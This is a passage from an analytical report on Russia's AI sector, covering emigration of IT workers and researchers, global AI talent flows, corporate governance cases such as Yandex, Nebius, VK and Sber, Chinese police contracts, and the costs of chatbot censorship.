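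Later official statements make the number harder to use. In April 2024 the ministry said that two-thirds of the people who left in 2022 had returned and that Russia's IT workforce had grown by 13% in a year to 857,000 (Interfax, *Two thirds of IT specialists who left Russia in 2022 returned*, 2024). That implies about 760,000 workers in 2022, whereas Shadayev's 10% implies a million, so the two statements must use different definitions of an IT worker. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* article in To Vima still reported that at least 100,000 had left in 2022 and not come back.

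The ministry also has a reason to play down the losses. In May 2022 Shadayev said that practically all the core staff of the big companies were still in Russia. Phone companies had just given the ministry data on the SIM cards of people who had left and returned, according to Interfax's *IT sector's backbone staff remains in Russia* (2022). SIM card data is a decent way to count departures, but it does not show whether the people who left trained language models or maintained shop websites.

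Anna Fedosova, who worked in Russia's technology sector and has since co-founded a start-up in Prague, told the *Journal* that 70% to 80% of Russia's most talented AI workers had left. She did not give a basis for this estimate. It may be too high, because an emigrant's professional friends are disproportionately likely to be emigrants too, and people who have left tend to think that the best have left. Her remark that top AI engineers are very hard to hire in Russia is more useful, because a founder would know about hiring.

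Wachs has better evidence on software developers. In 2021 researchers mapped the locations of very active programmers on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and Wachs checked the same profiles after the invasion. Of 15,543 developers who had been in Russia, 11.1% listed a new country by November 2022, compared with 2.8% in ten nearby countries. Another 13.2% had hidden their location or entered an invalid one, compared with 2.4% in the nearby countries. Some of these had presumably left too, and Wachs estimates that between 11% and 30% of the developers left Russia.

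The developers who left had been more productive and much better connected than those who stayed. They had contributed an average of 418 pieces of code in 2019 and 2020, compared with 301 for those who stayed, and they had 3.6 collaborators in Russia, compared with 1.4. When Wachs removed them from the network of collaborators, it broke up far more than when he removed the same number of developers at random. They also accounted for a fifth of Russian developers' collaborations with people abroad. The study is limited because some moves may have happened before the invasion, a freelancer in Moscow may claim to live elsewhere to keep foreign clients, and few of these developers do AI research.

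Fedosova is right only if the best AI workers left at six or seven times the confirmed rate for active developers. That is possible, since they had the best offers from abroad, but the evidence doesn't support a figure that high.

Academics moved less than programmers. Lovakov (2025), in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, found that Russia lost about 0.8% of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024, with computer science, mathematics and physics among the worst-hit fields. That adds up to roughly 2.4% over the three years. The rate is net of arrivals, and a move is recorded only when the researcher next publishes. University staff need a vacant post abroad before they can move, while programmers can work from anywhere with a laptop.

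Even a small net loss of researchers can do a lot of harm if it removes the next generation of them. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) reports that top master's and doctoral students in Russia now often plan careers abroad early in their studies. Moscow's institutions, including the main ones that train AI researchers, accounted for 23% of the departures it identified. Moscow also employs a large share of Russia's scientists, so this figure does not prove that scientists there were more likely to leave than those elsewhere.

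A fall in conference papers is weaker evidence of emigration than it appears. Across all fields, researchers at Russian institutions contributed to about 35,000 conference papers in 2021 but only 20,000 in 2022, according to Re: Russia (2024). A fall this fast must partly reflect boycotts and the difficulty of travelling or paying fees. In AI, the Russian Ministry of Science and Higher Education's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения* reports success, counting 111 papers by Russian specialists at top-level AI conferences in 2024. That is a small number, since NeurIPS, the largest of these conferences, alone now accepts more than 5,000 papers a year.

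The evidence on emigration is thinnest for the researchers closest to frontier work. One of Mironenko's anonymous sources knew of "at least a few" people with important positions in Yandex's language-model team who had gone abroad, some of them to OpenAI. Another said that a skilled person can live very well in Russia but cannot get the same money or professional satisfaction there as in the West. This is hearsay about a handful of people, but it is plausible, and in teams this small a handful could be most of the people who know how to run pre-training.

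### Where top AI researchers train and work

MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed, built the standard measure of where AI talent goes. Its Global AI Talent Tracker took authors of papers at NeurIPS, used the country of their first degree as a stand-in for origin, and recorded where they worked. The Economist applied the same method to almost 4,000 authors from the conference of December 2025. The 2019 figures below are from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

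| | First degree, 2019 | Workplace, 2019 | First degree, 2025 | Workplace, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29% | 11% | 50% | 37% |
| United States | 20% | 59% | 12% | 32% |

In 2019 China trained far more top researchers than it employed, while the United States employed three times as many as it trained. China still trains more than it employs, but the gap is proportionally much smaller. The American share fell from 59% to 32%, mainly because the NeurIPS conference grew from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to over 5,000 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of people in the American share still roughly doubled.

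Europe was a net exporter of AI researchers in 2019, with 17% of first degrees and 10% of jobs. Its share of jobs in 2025 was about 16%, based on the sum of the European countries on The Economist's chart, including Britain and Switzerland, although the two counts may define Europe differently. South Korea had 244 researchers on that chart and France had 103.

India is the clearest case of brain drain. Nearly all top AI researchers with Indian first degrees worked abroad in 2019, and only a fifth worked in India in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). These graduates made up 11% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2019. The Economist found 28 researchers working in India, the same number as in the United Arab Emirates, which has less than a hundredth of India's population.

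The study counted ten researchers working in Russia and six in Iran. These numbers are so small that another sample could easily have included five or eighteen in Russia by chance. Counting researchers by where they work also doesn't distinguish emigration from weak training, since Iran could have only six because hundreds left or because it never trained many.

Counts of NeurIPS authors measure published research, which includes less and less frontier work. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists need conference papers for promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. China's lead in NeurIPS authors therefore overstates its share of the people who can build a frontier model.

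Top researchers have also become less mobile. MacroPolo found that 42% worked outside their own country in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019.

### When emigration helps the country of origin

Some economists argue that emigration can leave a country with more skill than it would otherwise have had, an effect they call brain gain. Emigrants may return with new abilities, or stay abroad and send ideas, money and job offers home. More young people may also study a subject because they hope for a career abroad, and not all of them will leave.

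The incentive to study works only if the share who leave is modest. Suppose that the prospect of foreign jobs raises the number of graduates by a share *g* and that a share *p* of all graduates then emigrates. The country ends up with more graduates at home only if

(1 + *g*)(1 − *p*) > 1, or *g* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

If 10% leave, the number of graduates has to rise by a little over 11% to make up for the loss. If 80% leave, as among India's top AI researchers in 2022, there have to be more than five times as many. The argument is hard to believe for the best researchers, though it may well be right for ordinary programmers.

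Researchers who emigrate keep contacts in their home country, but these weaken. Scholars work mainly with colleagues in their country of origin before they move and mainly with colleagues in their new country afterwards, according to *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026). Continued contact also requires that emigrants want it and that both governments allow it. Returning is harder, because it requires a job at home that someone with foreign experience would accept and a government the person is willing to live under.

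China met these conditions, though it took a long time. The number of NeurIPS authors who had studied in China as undergraduates rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018, but so many worked abroad that MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* named brain drain as the problem. About a third of these authors at the 2019 conference had stayed in China. By 2025 the share was 68%, according to The Economist. Over the same period, the share of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned home rose from 12% to 28%.

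Jobs probably contributed more to this than patriotism did. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told KrASIA that five or ten years ago people had to come to the United States to do the best AI research, but that China now offers many opportunities at the forefront.

Most emigrants still don't go back. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-born researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there six years later and ten in China. The Economist's figure of 28% returning is compatible with this because it includes people who went home straight after their degrees. The ten were unusually influential. Two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. KrASIA cites another returnee, Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent.

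DeepSeek has relied heavily on researchers who never left China. Of the 201 DeepSeek authors whose affiliations Zegart and Johnston could trace, 111 had studied and worked only in China. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update, published by the Hoover Institution after DeepSeek released V4, covered a larger pool of 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had never left China.

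These counts rest on OpenAlex, a database that assigns papers to authors automatically and clearly mixes up some people who share a name. Its list of American institutions where DeepSeek's authors supposedly worked includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre, several drug companies and a charity for infants. OpenAlex also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in China. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* found that OpenAlex's labels also favour Western institutions. Both errors give foreign careers to people who never had them, so the true share of home-grown researchers is probably higher than 55%. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China.

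Zegart and Johnston also conclude that American universities train researchers who then leave. Their data are a poor test of this because everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's models. For the same reason, the update's finding that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is a better test because it began with people who were in the United States.

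Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that people who never left China are building its frontier AI. This is largely true of DeepSeek but false of Moonshot. Returnees who became professors may also have taught some of the people who stayed. But China's gains since 2019 owe more to training many more researchers and keeping them than to winning back emigrants.

Russia meets almost none of the conditions for benefiting from emigration. War and repression push people out, and researchers who return lose access to good chips. Foreign universities cut their links with Russian AI research after the invasion of Ukraine, according to Defense One, and Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that institutions abroad often look unfavourably on past ties to Russian ones. Wachs expects Russia to experience many of the harms of brain drain and few of the benefits. Mikhail Burtsev, an AI researcher who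 left in September 2022 and now works in London, told the Bloomberg columnist Lionel Laurent that the effect would be "big" over time.

Some evidence suggests that the losses may not be permanent. If two-thirds of the IT workers really have returned, many departures were temporary. Russia also recovered from an earlier exodus. About 1,000 mathematicians left for the United States in the early 1990s, and Times Higher Education reports that those abroad were cited three times as often as those at home, but by 2009 Russia was no longer losing more researchers than it gained. That recovery took more than fifteen years, during most of which Russia was opening up to foreign science. The state once paid for Russians to study abroad and offered "mega-grants" to attract leading scientists, but those programmes have faded or lost their relevance, according to T-invariant's *Ask not what Europe can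 do for you*. Many exiled scientists hold only short-term posts, so some might return if the politics changed.

### Keeping researchers and winning them back

Higher pay is the simplest remedy, and it helps persuade people who are undecided. Average IT wages in Russia rose in 2023, and the state opened research centres in cities such as Kazan and Novosibirsk. Dobrynin calls these efforts "a drop in the ocean". China's Qiming Plan offers returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000) a year, along with research grants and help with housing. Top American laboratories pay far more, so the plan probably works because China also has interesting jobs. Russia could match the salary for a few dozen people, but it would struggle to give them enough compute to use their skills.

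Draft exemptions address the fear of conscription, which money can't. After Russia announced its mobilisation in September 2022, the Defence Ministry said it would not draft men who worked in certain industries, including IT companies, telecoms and banks (Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022)). The exemption did not stop the second wave of departures. The share of Wachs's developers who listed a new country rose from 7.4% in June to 11.1% in November. More might have left without the exemption, but it works only if people trust a government at war to keep its promise. An exemption that depends on a man's employer also makes it risky for him to change jobs or start a company.

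Travel bans can keep people in a country. Ukraine forbade most men of military age to leave, and only 4.2% of its developers on GitHub listed a new country by November 2022, although Ukraine was under attack. Wachs notes that many may also have stayed to defend it. But a ban has serious drawbacks for a state that wants frontier research. It cuts researchers off from conferences and foreign colleagues, gives students a reason to leave before it applies to them, and deters emigrants from visiting because they might not be able to leave again. Restrictions on remote work have a similar flaw. According to The Moscow Times, Shadayev advised against strict limits because they would push emigrants who still worked for Russian companies into foreign ones.

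The Russian government is also trying to train replacements for the researchers who have left. Moscow State University launched an AI faculty in April 2026 and planned to admit its first 72 students that September. Half the places are for undergraduates and half for postgraduates, according to bne IntelliNews' *Putin’s alleged daughter said to head Moscow State University AI ecosystem*. Sponsors pay for more than half of the places. The faculty is one of a group of AI institutions around Katerina Tikhonova, Putin's daughter. Ostrovsky (2026), in *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem*, points out that she has a doctorate in mathematics but has published no AI research.

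Seventy-two students a year is more than double DeepSeek's core team of about 31 people. If most of these students were excellent and stayed in Russia, the faculty could staff a strong laboratory within a few years. But the undergraduates will not finish before about 2030, and they need teachers who have trained large models, whom foreign laboratories also want to hire. Graduates will then face the same choice between Russia and the West as Yandex's engineers did, and their better degrees will make it easier to find work abroad.

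The faculty's students will get time on the MSU-270 supercomputer, which most of the university's scientists cannot use. The Moscow Times (2026) describes the whole complex as closed. Concentrating scarce chips on a few people may be sensible, but choosing them by their connections gives everyone else another reason to leave.

### US immigration policy

American policy affects these flows more than most of the remedies above do, because the United States still attracts more foreign AI researchers than any other country. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the visa delays and suspicion of espionage that Chinese students have faced since 2018. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked about its links with China. That June the Trump administration barred most Iranians from entering the country, and in September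 it put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main work visa for foreign engineers.

It is too early to measure the effect on AI research. The researchers in The Economist's sample submitted their papers in the spring of 2025, before the ban and the fee. The most likely early effect is on students who have not yet moved. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of China's talented researchers are choosing to stay at home from the start, though those already in America rarely leave.

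India could gain the most among the non-leading states, because Indians receive the majority of H-1B visas and many top researchers with Indian degrees work in America. It would need laboratories that could employ them, or they would go to Britain, Canada or the Gulf. Russia has less to gain. Only 12% of the developers Wachs traced chose the United States, though it was their most popular destination, and Germany and Switzerland are also among the main destinations for Russian academics. A Russian who cannot get an American visa is more likely to try one of those countries than to go home.

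## How weak corporate governance holds back AI companies

Researchers who stay in their own country need an employer that will fund years of work before earning anything back. Their chances of finding one depend partly on corporate governance, which here means clear control and secure ownership rather than agreement among directors. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, but nobody seized the company, and its investors could still rely on American courts.

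### How insecure ownership discourages research

Owners may fear that the state or a well-connected rival will take their company. Suppose that investors could earn a return of *r* a year elsewhere and that the company has a chance *h* of being lost each year. For every rouble they put into a project that pays off after *T* years, they need a successful project to return

((1 + *r*) / (1 − *h*))^*T* roubles.

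If *r* is 10% and there is no risk of expropriation, a seven-year research programme has to return 1.9 times the money invested. If the yearly risk of expropriation is 10%, it has to return 4.1 times. For a one-year project, the same risk raises the figure only from 1.10 to 1.22. Owners who fear expropriation may therefore keep investing, but in products that pay off quickly.

High interest rates have a similar effect because they raise *r*, so short-term investment doesn't prove that owners fear expropriation. Valery Babushkin, who wrote a book on designing machine-learning systems, was complaining about credit rather than the courts when he told Mironenko that Russian AI developers need large investments at a time when money is expensive and scarce.

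Governance is also weak when the state or its allies choose a company's managers and goals. Managers who owe their jobs to officials have good reason to prefer projects that officials can announce over experiments that will probably fail, which are hard to defend to a minister. But a state can wait longer for results than most private investors, so this weakness doesn't always reduce research.

Outside investors need accounts they can trust and courts that will hear their complaints. Without these, they pay less for each share. Suppose a start-up raises a fifth of its true value in each of three rounds. A founder who gets the full price keeps 51% of the company, while one who gets half price has to sell 40% each time and keeps 22%. This problem especially affects frontier AI companies because they have to raise money repeatedly.

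Sanctions make it harder for companies to publish honest accounts. Moscow State University disguised the Nvidia parts in its tender documents, and a company that buys chips through middlemen has a similar reason to hide what it owns, even from its investors.

### Kiselev's case against a Russian OpenAI

The economist Aleksei Kiselev blames Russia's institutions for its weakness in AI. The argument of Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, depends on four premises:

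1. A small circle holds power in Russia, and neither independent courts nor political competitors restrain it.
2. Members of this circle can take successful companies, and they have a motive to stop innovators who threaten their position.
3. Entrepreneurs who expect this leave the country or stop investing.
4. State-backed companies cannot replace them.

Kiselev concludes that a Russian OpenAI is "nothing but a pipe dream".

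The article's main example of expropriation is Iran, where Kiselev says members of the elite took over the local equivalents of Amazon and Uber. As evidence that entrepreneurs leave, Kiselev cites Nebius, a cloud company that came out of Yandex, and Plata, a Latin American digital bank whose founders all used to work at the Russian bank Tinkoff. Gateway House's *The Kremlin* reports that at least eight technology companies founded in Russia have moved abroad, including Oz Forensics and Diagnocat.

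Some of Kiselev's evidence predates the full-scale war. In 2020 the Russian stock market was worth 45% of GDP, compared with 80% in China and 195% in the United States. Russian research spending has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010. These figures suggest that Russia had trouble financing new companies before the chip ban, though they don't show that insecure property was the reason.

Kiselev acknowledges that war, sanctions and emigration have widened Russia's technological gap. The article also names Wildberries and Ozon, online retailers that grew large inside Russia, which shows private entrepreneurs could succeed there. Online shops may be safer investments than AI laboratories because they earn money sooner. But Kiselev goes too far in concluding that every regime run by a small circle is bound to stagnate technologically, since China's best AI models trail the American ones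 by only months.

The historian Loren Graham made a similar argument well before the current AI race. *Lonely Ideas* describes three centuries of Russian inventions that the country failed to turn into successful industries. According to Kiselev, Graham told Russia's leaders at a 2016 forum in St Petersburg that they wanted "the milk without the cow".

*Historian of science Loren R. Graham on the mistakes Russian leaders make* describes how Pavel Yablochkov lit streets in Paris with electric lamps before Edison and grew rich in France, then went bankrupt selling the same lamps in Russia. Graham also notes that two Soviet physicists shared a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, but Russia has only about 1% of the world laser market. Graham blames unfair courts, investors who prefer oil and gas, and leaders who treat successful entrepreneurs as rivals.

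These cases don't isolate the effect of corporate governance. France was a richer market for electric lamps than Russia, and the Soviet Union had no private companies to sell lasers. Graham also chose famous failures, and a fair test would also include Russian inventions that became successful businesses.

### Yandex and Nebius

Yandex started in the late 1990s, came to dominate Russian internet search and ride-hailing, and listed its Dutch parent company on the Nasdaq. Daily Sabah describes it as one of the few Russian companies that, before the invasion of Ukraine, could have become a global business.

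The war forced the Dutch parent, Yandex N.V., to give up its Russian business. The Russian government has to approve sales by foreign owners and demands a discount of at least 50%. After about 18 months of talks with the Kremlin, Yandex N.V. agreed in February 2024 to sell to a group of Russian buyers. It put the fair value of its assets at 918 billion roubles ($10.2 billion), according to The Moscow Times. The deal valued the business at about $5.4 billion, which the buyers paid partly in Yandex N.V.'s own shares. Yandex N.V. received $2.8 billion in cash, according to its announcement, *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses*.

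Russia has since made leaving even more expensive for owners from countries it considers unfriendly. They must promise the Russian budget a "voluntary" payment of at least 35% of the undiscounted market value, up from 15% in 2024, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Russian Countermeasures*. An owner who sells at half price and makes this payment keeps at most 15% of the company's market value. Any foreigner thinking of financing a Russian laboratory has to allow for that potential loss.

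Yandex N.V. kept 1,300 employees and four businesses, in cloud computing, data labelling, self-driving cars and education technology. It renamed itself Nebius Group, with Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, as chief executive. Nebius (2025) announced in September that it would supply Microsoft with AI computing from a new data centre in New Jersey. The contract is worth $17.4 billion through 2031 and could reach $19.4 billion, according to TechRadar's *Nebius and Microsoft to collaborate on multi-billion AI infrastructure agreement*.

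Nebius's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $981 million, nearly seven times as much as a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3*. Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) reports that the company expects to invest about $27 billion in 2026 and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027. The planned investment for 2026 is more than ten times the estimated AI hardware budget of all Russian companies combined.

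For Kiselev, Nebius shows what Russian entrepreneurs can do where institutions restrain governments and elites. But leaving Russia also gave the company access to Nvidia chips and Western customers. Even with perfect courts, Nebius would have failed in Moscow without chips. Kiselev replies that Microsoft could not have signed a deal like its one with Nebius with a company in Russia, even without sanctions, because Russian agencies could demand access to its data. That seems right for a contract of this size.

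Nebius earned $974 million of its $981 million revenue from its AI cloud. Its success shows that former Yandex managers can build and rent out data centres, but it doesn't show that they would have trained a frontier model.

Yandex's record before the sale suggests that governance was not the main obstacle. Yandex trained YaLM from scratch and published it only two years after OpenAI's larger GPT-3. Russian courts were weak then too, but Yandex had been able to buy chips. Its Russian successor now builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The loss of chips, the departure of engineers and the change of owners all happened within about two years, so Yandex's history can't show how much harm the new owners did by themselves.

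### How VK and Tinkoff changed hands

The social network VK came under state control before the full-scale war. Its founder, Pavel Durov, left Russia in 2014, and the businessman Alisher Usmanov acquired 52% of MF Technologies, the holding company that controls VK. In December 2021 Usmanov sold that stake to the insurer Sogaz, and Gazprombank transferred its stake to Gazprom-Media. Gateway House treats Sogaz and Gazprom-Media as subsidiaries of the gas company Gazprom and puts their joint holding at 68%. The government owns 50.2% of Gazprom.

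A chain like this lets the government control a company while bearing only part of the cost of its decisions. If Gazprom owned both subsidiaries outright, the government's share of the holding company's profits and losses would be 50.2% of 68%, or about 34%. Suppose an order to VK costs the holding company 100 million roubles and has a political value to the government of 40 million. The government bears only about 34 million of the cost, so it has a reason to give the order even though the owners as a group lose.

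VK's shares have lost more than 80% of their value in five years, despite state support and little competition, according to Kiselev. Kiselev uses VK to illustrate the damage from war, sanctions and emigration, rather than from bad ownership. Comparing VK with privately owned Russian technology companies over the same period would better test the effect of state control.

Oleg Tinkov's account of losing Tinkoff, now T-Bank, fits the fear of expropriation more directly. Tinkov publicly criticised the invasion, and says the Kremlin then forced him to sell his 35% stake without a chance to negotiate. Interros, controlled by the businessman Vladimir Potanin, took over the bank. If Tinkov is right, founders in Russia have to keep quiet about politics to keep their property. But the bank has continued to develop AI models under its new owner, using Qwen as a base.

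The state can acquire companies without threatening their owners. In 2025 the state-owned agricultural bank Rosselkhozbank bought half of Avito, a classified advertising site, from a private investment firm. bne IntelliNews' *Russian state banks buy into e-commerce with Sber and Ozon deal next* cites a newspaper report linking a possible sale by the conglomerate AFK Sistema to its financial troubles. Sistema lost 222.2 billion roubles in 2025 and had net debt of 368.2 billion. When credit is this expensive, private owners may sell to state banks because few other buyers can pay.

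### Sber and state money

Sber, which is half owned by the Finance Ministry, is a possible counterexample to the claim that state companies cannot replace entrepreneurs. It kept training models from scratch when other Russian developers turned to Qwen, and in Sber's own tests GigaChat 4 performs as well as good open-weight models. As a huge bank, Sber can fund years of research from its profits, and its main owner wants a Russian model even if a foreign one would be cheaper.

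The state also pays for riskier work at smaller companies. The National Technology Initiative, a programme for developing new markets, often absorbs the losses of start-ups it co-founded, according to Gateway House. The Skolkovo technology hub gives promising companies tax exemptions and grants of up to $5 million. The largest grant would be a substantial help to a company that analyses medical scans, but it would buy a language-model developer fewer than 170 H100 chips.

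Sber is therefore one of very few Russian companies with enough money to develop large models. If its researchers choose the wrong method, there are few competing Russian laboratories that might have chosen a better one. Kiselev describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. Customers who would buy a Russian model anyway put little pressure on Sber to match the best foreign ones.

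Sber has also bought into chipmaking. In January 2026 it paid 27 billion roubles for 41.9% of Element Group, which makes more than half of Russia's electronic components, according to Interfax's *Sber buys 41.9% of Element Group for 27 bln rubles* (2026). At that price, the whole group is worth about 64 billion roubles, roughly what Russian customers spent on AI accelerators in 2025. Rostec, the state defence corporation, kept its 41.66% stake.

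Sber acquired most of its stake in Element from Sistema, which took over the management of one Element company, Robot Corporation, as part of the deal. Sistema said this would avoid competition with Rostec's and Sber's projects in that field. The deal may give Element a richer, more patient owner, but dividing up a market in this way removes one of the main reasons for companies to do better research.

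### An institute with powerful friends

Political connections also affect research outside companies. In 2020 Moscow State University put Katerina Tikhonova, Putin's daughter, in charge of a new AI institute. IOL reported that she already ran publicly funded projects and that the university would receive 890 million roubles ($13.6 million) in state funding.

The institute organises the annual Data Fusion Awards with money from the state bank VTB. According to T-invariant, the institute won VTB's special science prize at the 2026 awards. The jury could have decided honestly, but outsiders can learn little about the quality of the institute's research from a prize it won at its own event.

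VTB and the metals billionaire Oleg Deripaska back Moscow State University's new AI faculty. A member of the Russian Academy of Sciences told T-invariant that its creation looked like a turf war, since existing departments could have taught the same students. Meduza's *Moscow State University opens AI school tied to Putin’s daughter* (2026) also reports oversight by the FSB, Russia's security service.

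A powerful patron can also help researchers. Tikhonova's name probably makes it easier to get money and chips, and the faculty's head, Ivan Oseledets, is a professor who also runs a separate AI research institute. But nobody outside Tikhonova's circle can easily move those resources to a better team. The Kremlin also plans to direct AI policy through a presidential commission, the National Artificial Intelligence Headquarters, according to bne IntelliNews.

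### What Chinese police contracts did for innovation

China is a difficult case for Kiselev's argument because its rulers also face few legal limits. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether the Chinese state's demand for surveillance helps or hurts companies that make facial-recognition software. They combined records of local unrest, police purchases and the new software each supplier registered with the government.

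For each company, they compared output before and after its first police contract in a prefecture that had just experienced above-median unrest. Two years after the contract, the companies had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of these were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contract, which makes it less likely that the police had picked companies that would have grown anyway.

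The contracts might have helped only because they brought political connections. To check this, Beraja and colleagues compared police suppliers with companies whose first contracts came from other government agencies in places with as much unrest. The police suppliers still gained 9.8 more products. When the researchers allowed for company size and contract value, the difference fell to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant. A version that used the weather to predict unrest gave a significant difference of 4.1. Allowing for contract value may be too strict, because the money is one of the ways a contract helps. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

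Police suppliers were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting, although only 1% of companies with such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. A few large groups probably account for much of this result, because the calculation gave more weight to companies with many subsidiaries.

A police contract gives a company money and access to government data, such as camera footage, that it can use to improve commercial products. Beraja and colleagues suggest that it may also make property safer, because a ruler who keeps needing new surveillance software has a reason not to rob the people who write it. This directly challenges Kiselev's premise that the elite will take from successful innovators or stop them. But the protection is not guaranteed, and they cite Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, as an example of how exposed even China's most successful entrepreneurs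 are. Alibaba still went on to develop Qwen.

The results don't show that repression made China an AI power, and Beraja and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. They counted new products, most of which were small improvements. They found no sign that the contracts hurt other facial-recognition companies, but they could not tell whether the boom drew money and people away from other kinds of AI.

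### Whether frontier models respond in the same way

State-backed companies in the Gulf have also built capable AI models with imported chips and researchers, so state money can support more than surveillance. But there are several reasons to doubt that the effect of Chinese police contracts would extend to frontier models.

Police forces own the data that a facial-recognition company needs, and they want to buy its product. They have less to offer the developer of a general language model, which mostly needs compute and a broad collection of text and tasks. Facial recognition is also much cheaper to develop, so a few contracts can support a company that makes it. A frontier developer needs billions of dollars, usually from investors who want some assurance that they will get their money back.

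The two technologies also differ politically. Facial recognition helps a government identify protesters, while a chatbot may tell millions of people things the government doesn't want them to hear.

Russia's record fits these doubts. Beraja and colleagues cite an American government test of facial-recognition algorithms in which Chinese and Russian companies held five of the top ten places. Rostec owns 12.5% of NTechLab, a Russian company that has facial-recognition systems in most of the country's regions. Russia's language models, developed under the same courts and ruling circle, are far from the frontier. However, the facial-recognition ranking dates from before the worst effects of the chip shortage, and facial recognition needs far fewer chips than language models do.

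China's language models are better evidence that insecure ownership does not prevent near-frontier research. DeepSeek began with money from its founder's hedge fund, so it did not first have to win outside investors' trust. China also has many rival developers, so if officials ruined one, its engineers could join another and the research would continue. Losing Sber's AI team would end most of Russia's work on training large models from scratch.

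Kiselev's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about Russia than as a general rule. Insecure ownership makes long-term research more expensive everywhere, but Russia has less private capital and fewer competing laboratories to make up for it.

### What censorship costs developers

Russian chatbots cannot discuss the war, LGBT rights or criticism of Putin, according to Mironenko. Sber enforces this with a separate censorship model, which Mironenko says is so strict that GigaChat is "simply unusable". This is probably an exaggeration and predates the newest GigaChat models, but a strict filter can easily spoil a good chatbot.

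Suppose 1% of questions are on forbidden topics, and the filter blocks 99% of those but also 5% of harmless questions. Out of 10,000 questions, it correctly blocks 99 and wrongly blocks 495, so five out of six refusals are mistakes. Sber could loosen the filter, but more forbidden answers would get through. Those could get the bank into trouble with the authorities, whereas an unnecessary refusal only annoys a customer, so Sber's managers have good reason to keep the filter strict.

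The filter itself takes little away from frontier research because it can work separately from the main model. Its indirect effects may be larger. Engineers have to retest the restrictions for every new model and whenever the chatbot gains an ability such as web search, which can bring forbidden material back in. Developers also have fewer conversations to learn from when users give up on the chatbot.

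Chinese developers also have to censor their chatbots, yet their best models are within months of the frontier. Censorship therefore cannot explain much of Russia's gap in research capacity, though it may explain why some Russians pay for ChatGPT through middlemen. A Russian company that builds on Qwen may have to add Russia's restrictions to the Chinese ones Alibaba trained into the model.

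## Which shortage matters most when countries are compared

Within a few months in 2022, Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, technology workers left in large numbers, and sanctions cut off foreign capital (The Moscow Times, 2024). Any of these losses could have caused much of the decline that followed, so Russia's case alone does not show which did the most damage.

Two other changes make the problem harder. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and from then on a competitive laboratory needed far more of every resource. The war also began to take money from science. *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty* (Ignatov and Kerimi, 2025) cites plans to cut the state budget for applied research from 458 billion roubles in 2024 to 260 billion in 2026, a fall of 43%. AI has its own federal programme, so the cut may have partly spared it.

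### Russian AI before the invasion

Until February 2022, Russian companies could buy any chips they could afford. According to T-invariant, foreign suppliers delivered, installed and tuned the machines. Sber's Christofari supercomputer was linked to Microsoft's cloud for extra capacity. Most of the people who later emigrated were still in the country. If the losses of 2022 fully explained Russia's weakness, its research should have been strong before then.

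Konaev and Dunham (2020), in *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, counted 7,095 English-language AI papers with an author at a Russian institution. Russian output grew more than sixfold over the period, but American researchers published 271,464 papers and Chinese researchers 262,112, each nearly forty times as many. The count misses work in Russian and much of what companies do, but the gap is too large for those omissions to explain.

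Konaev and Dunham blame low spending, weak business funding and a shortage of mid-career scientists. People aged 40 to 59 made up less than a third of Russia's researchers, compared with nearly 60% in countries that publish a lot. People in that age group would have started their careers around the 1990s, when many Russian scientists emigrated or gave up research. If that explains the shortage, Russia had still not recovered from that brain drain when the next one began.

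Russia was also short of money and computers. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), Russia had three of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, while China had 228 and the United States 117. Russia had 168 AI start-ups, some of them twenty or thirty years old, compared with 6,903 in the United States. The article, published eighteen months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, concluded that Russia had essentially no chance of catching up with either country, even if it made AI its highest priority.

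The best counterevidence is Yandex's YaLM. When it came out in 2022, it was the largest model of its kind available under a licence that allowed commercial use, according to The Hindu's *Russia’s Yandex opens public access to AI large language model*. But the government's AI strategy had focused on defence, manufacturing and agriculture, and Mironenko reports that nobody in Russia had stocked up on expensive GPUs before the war.

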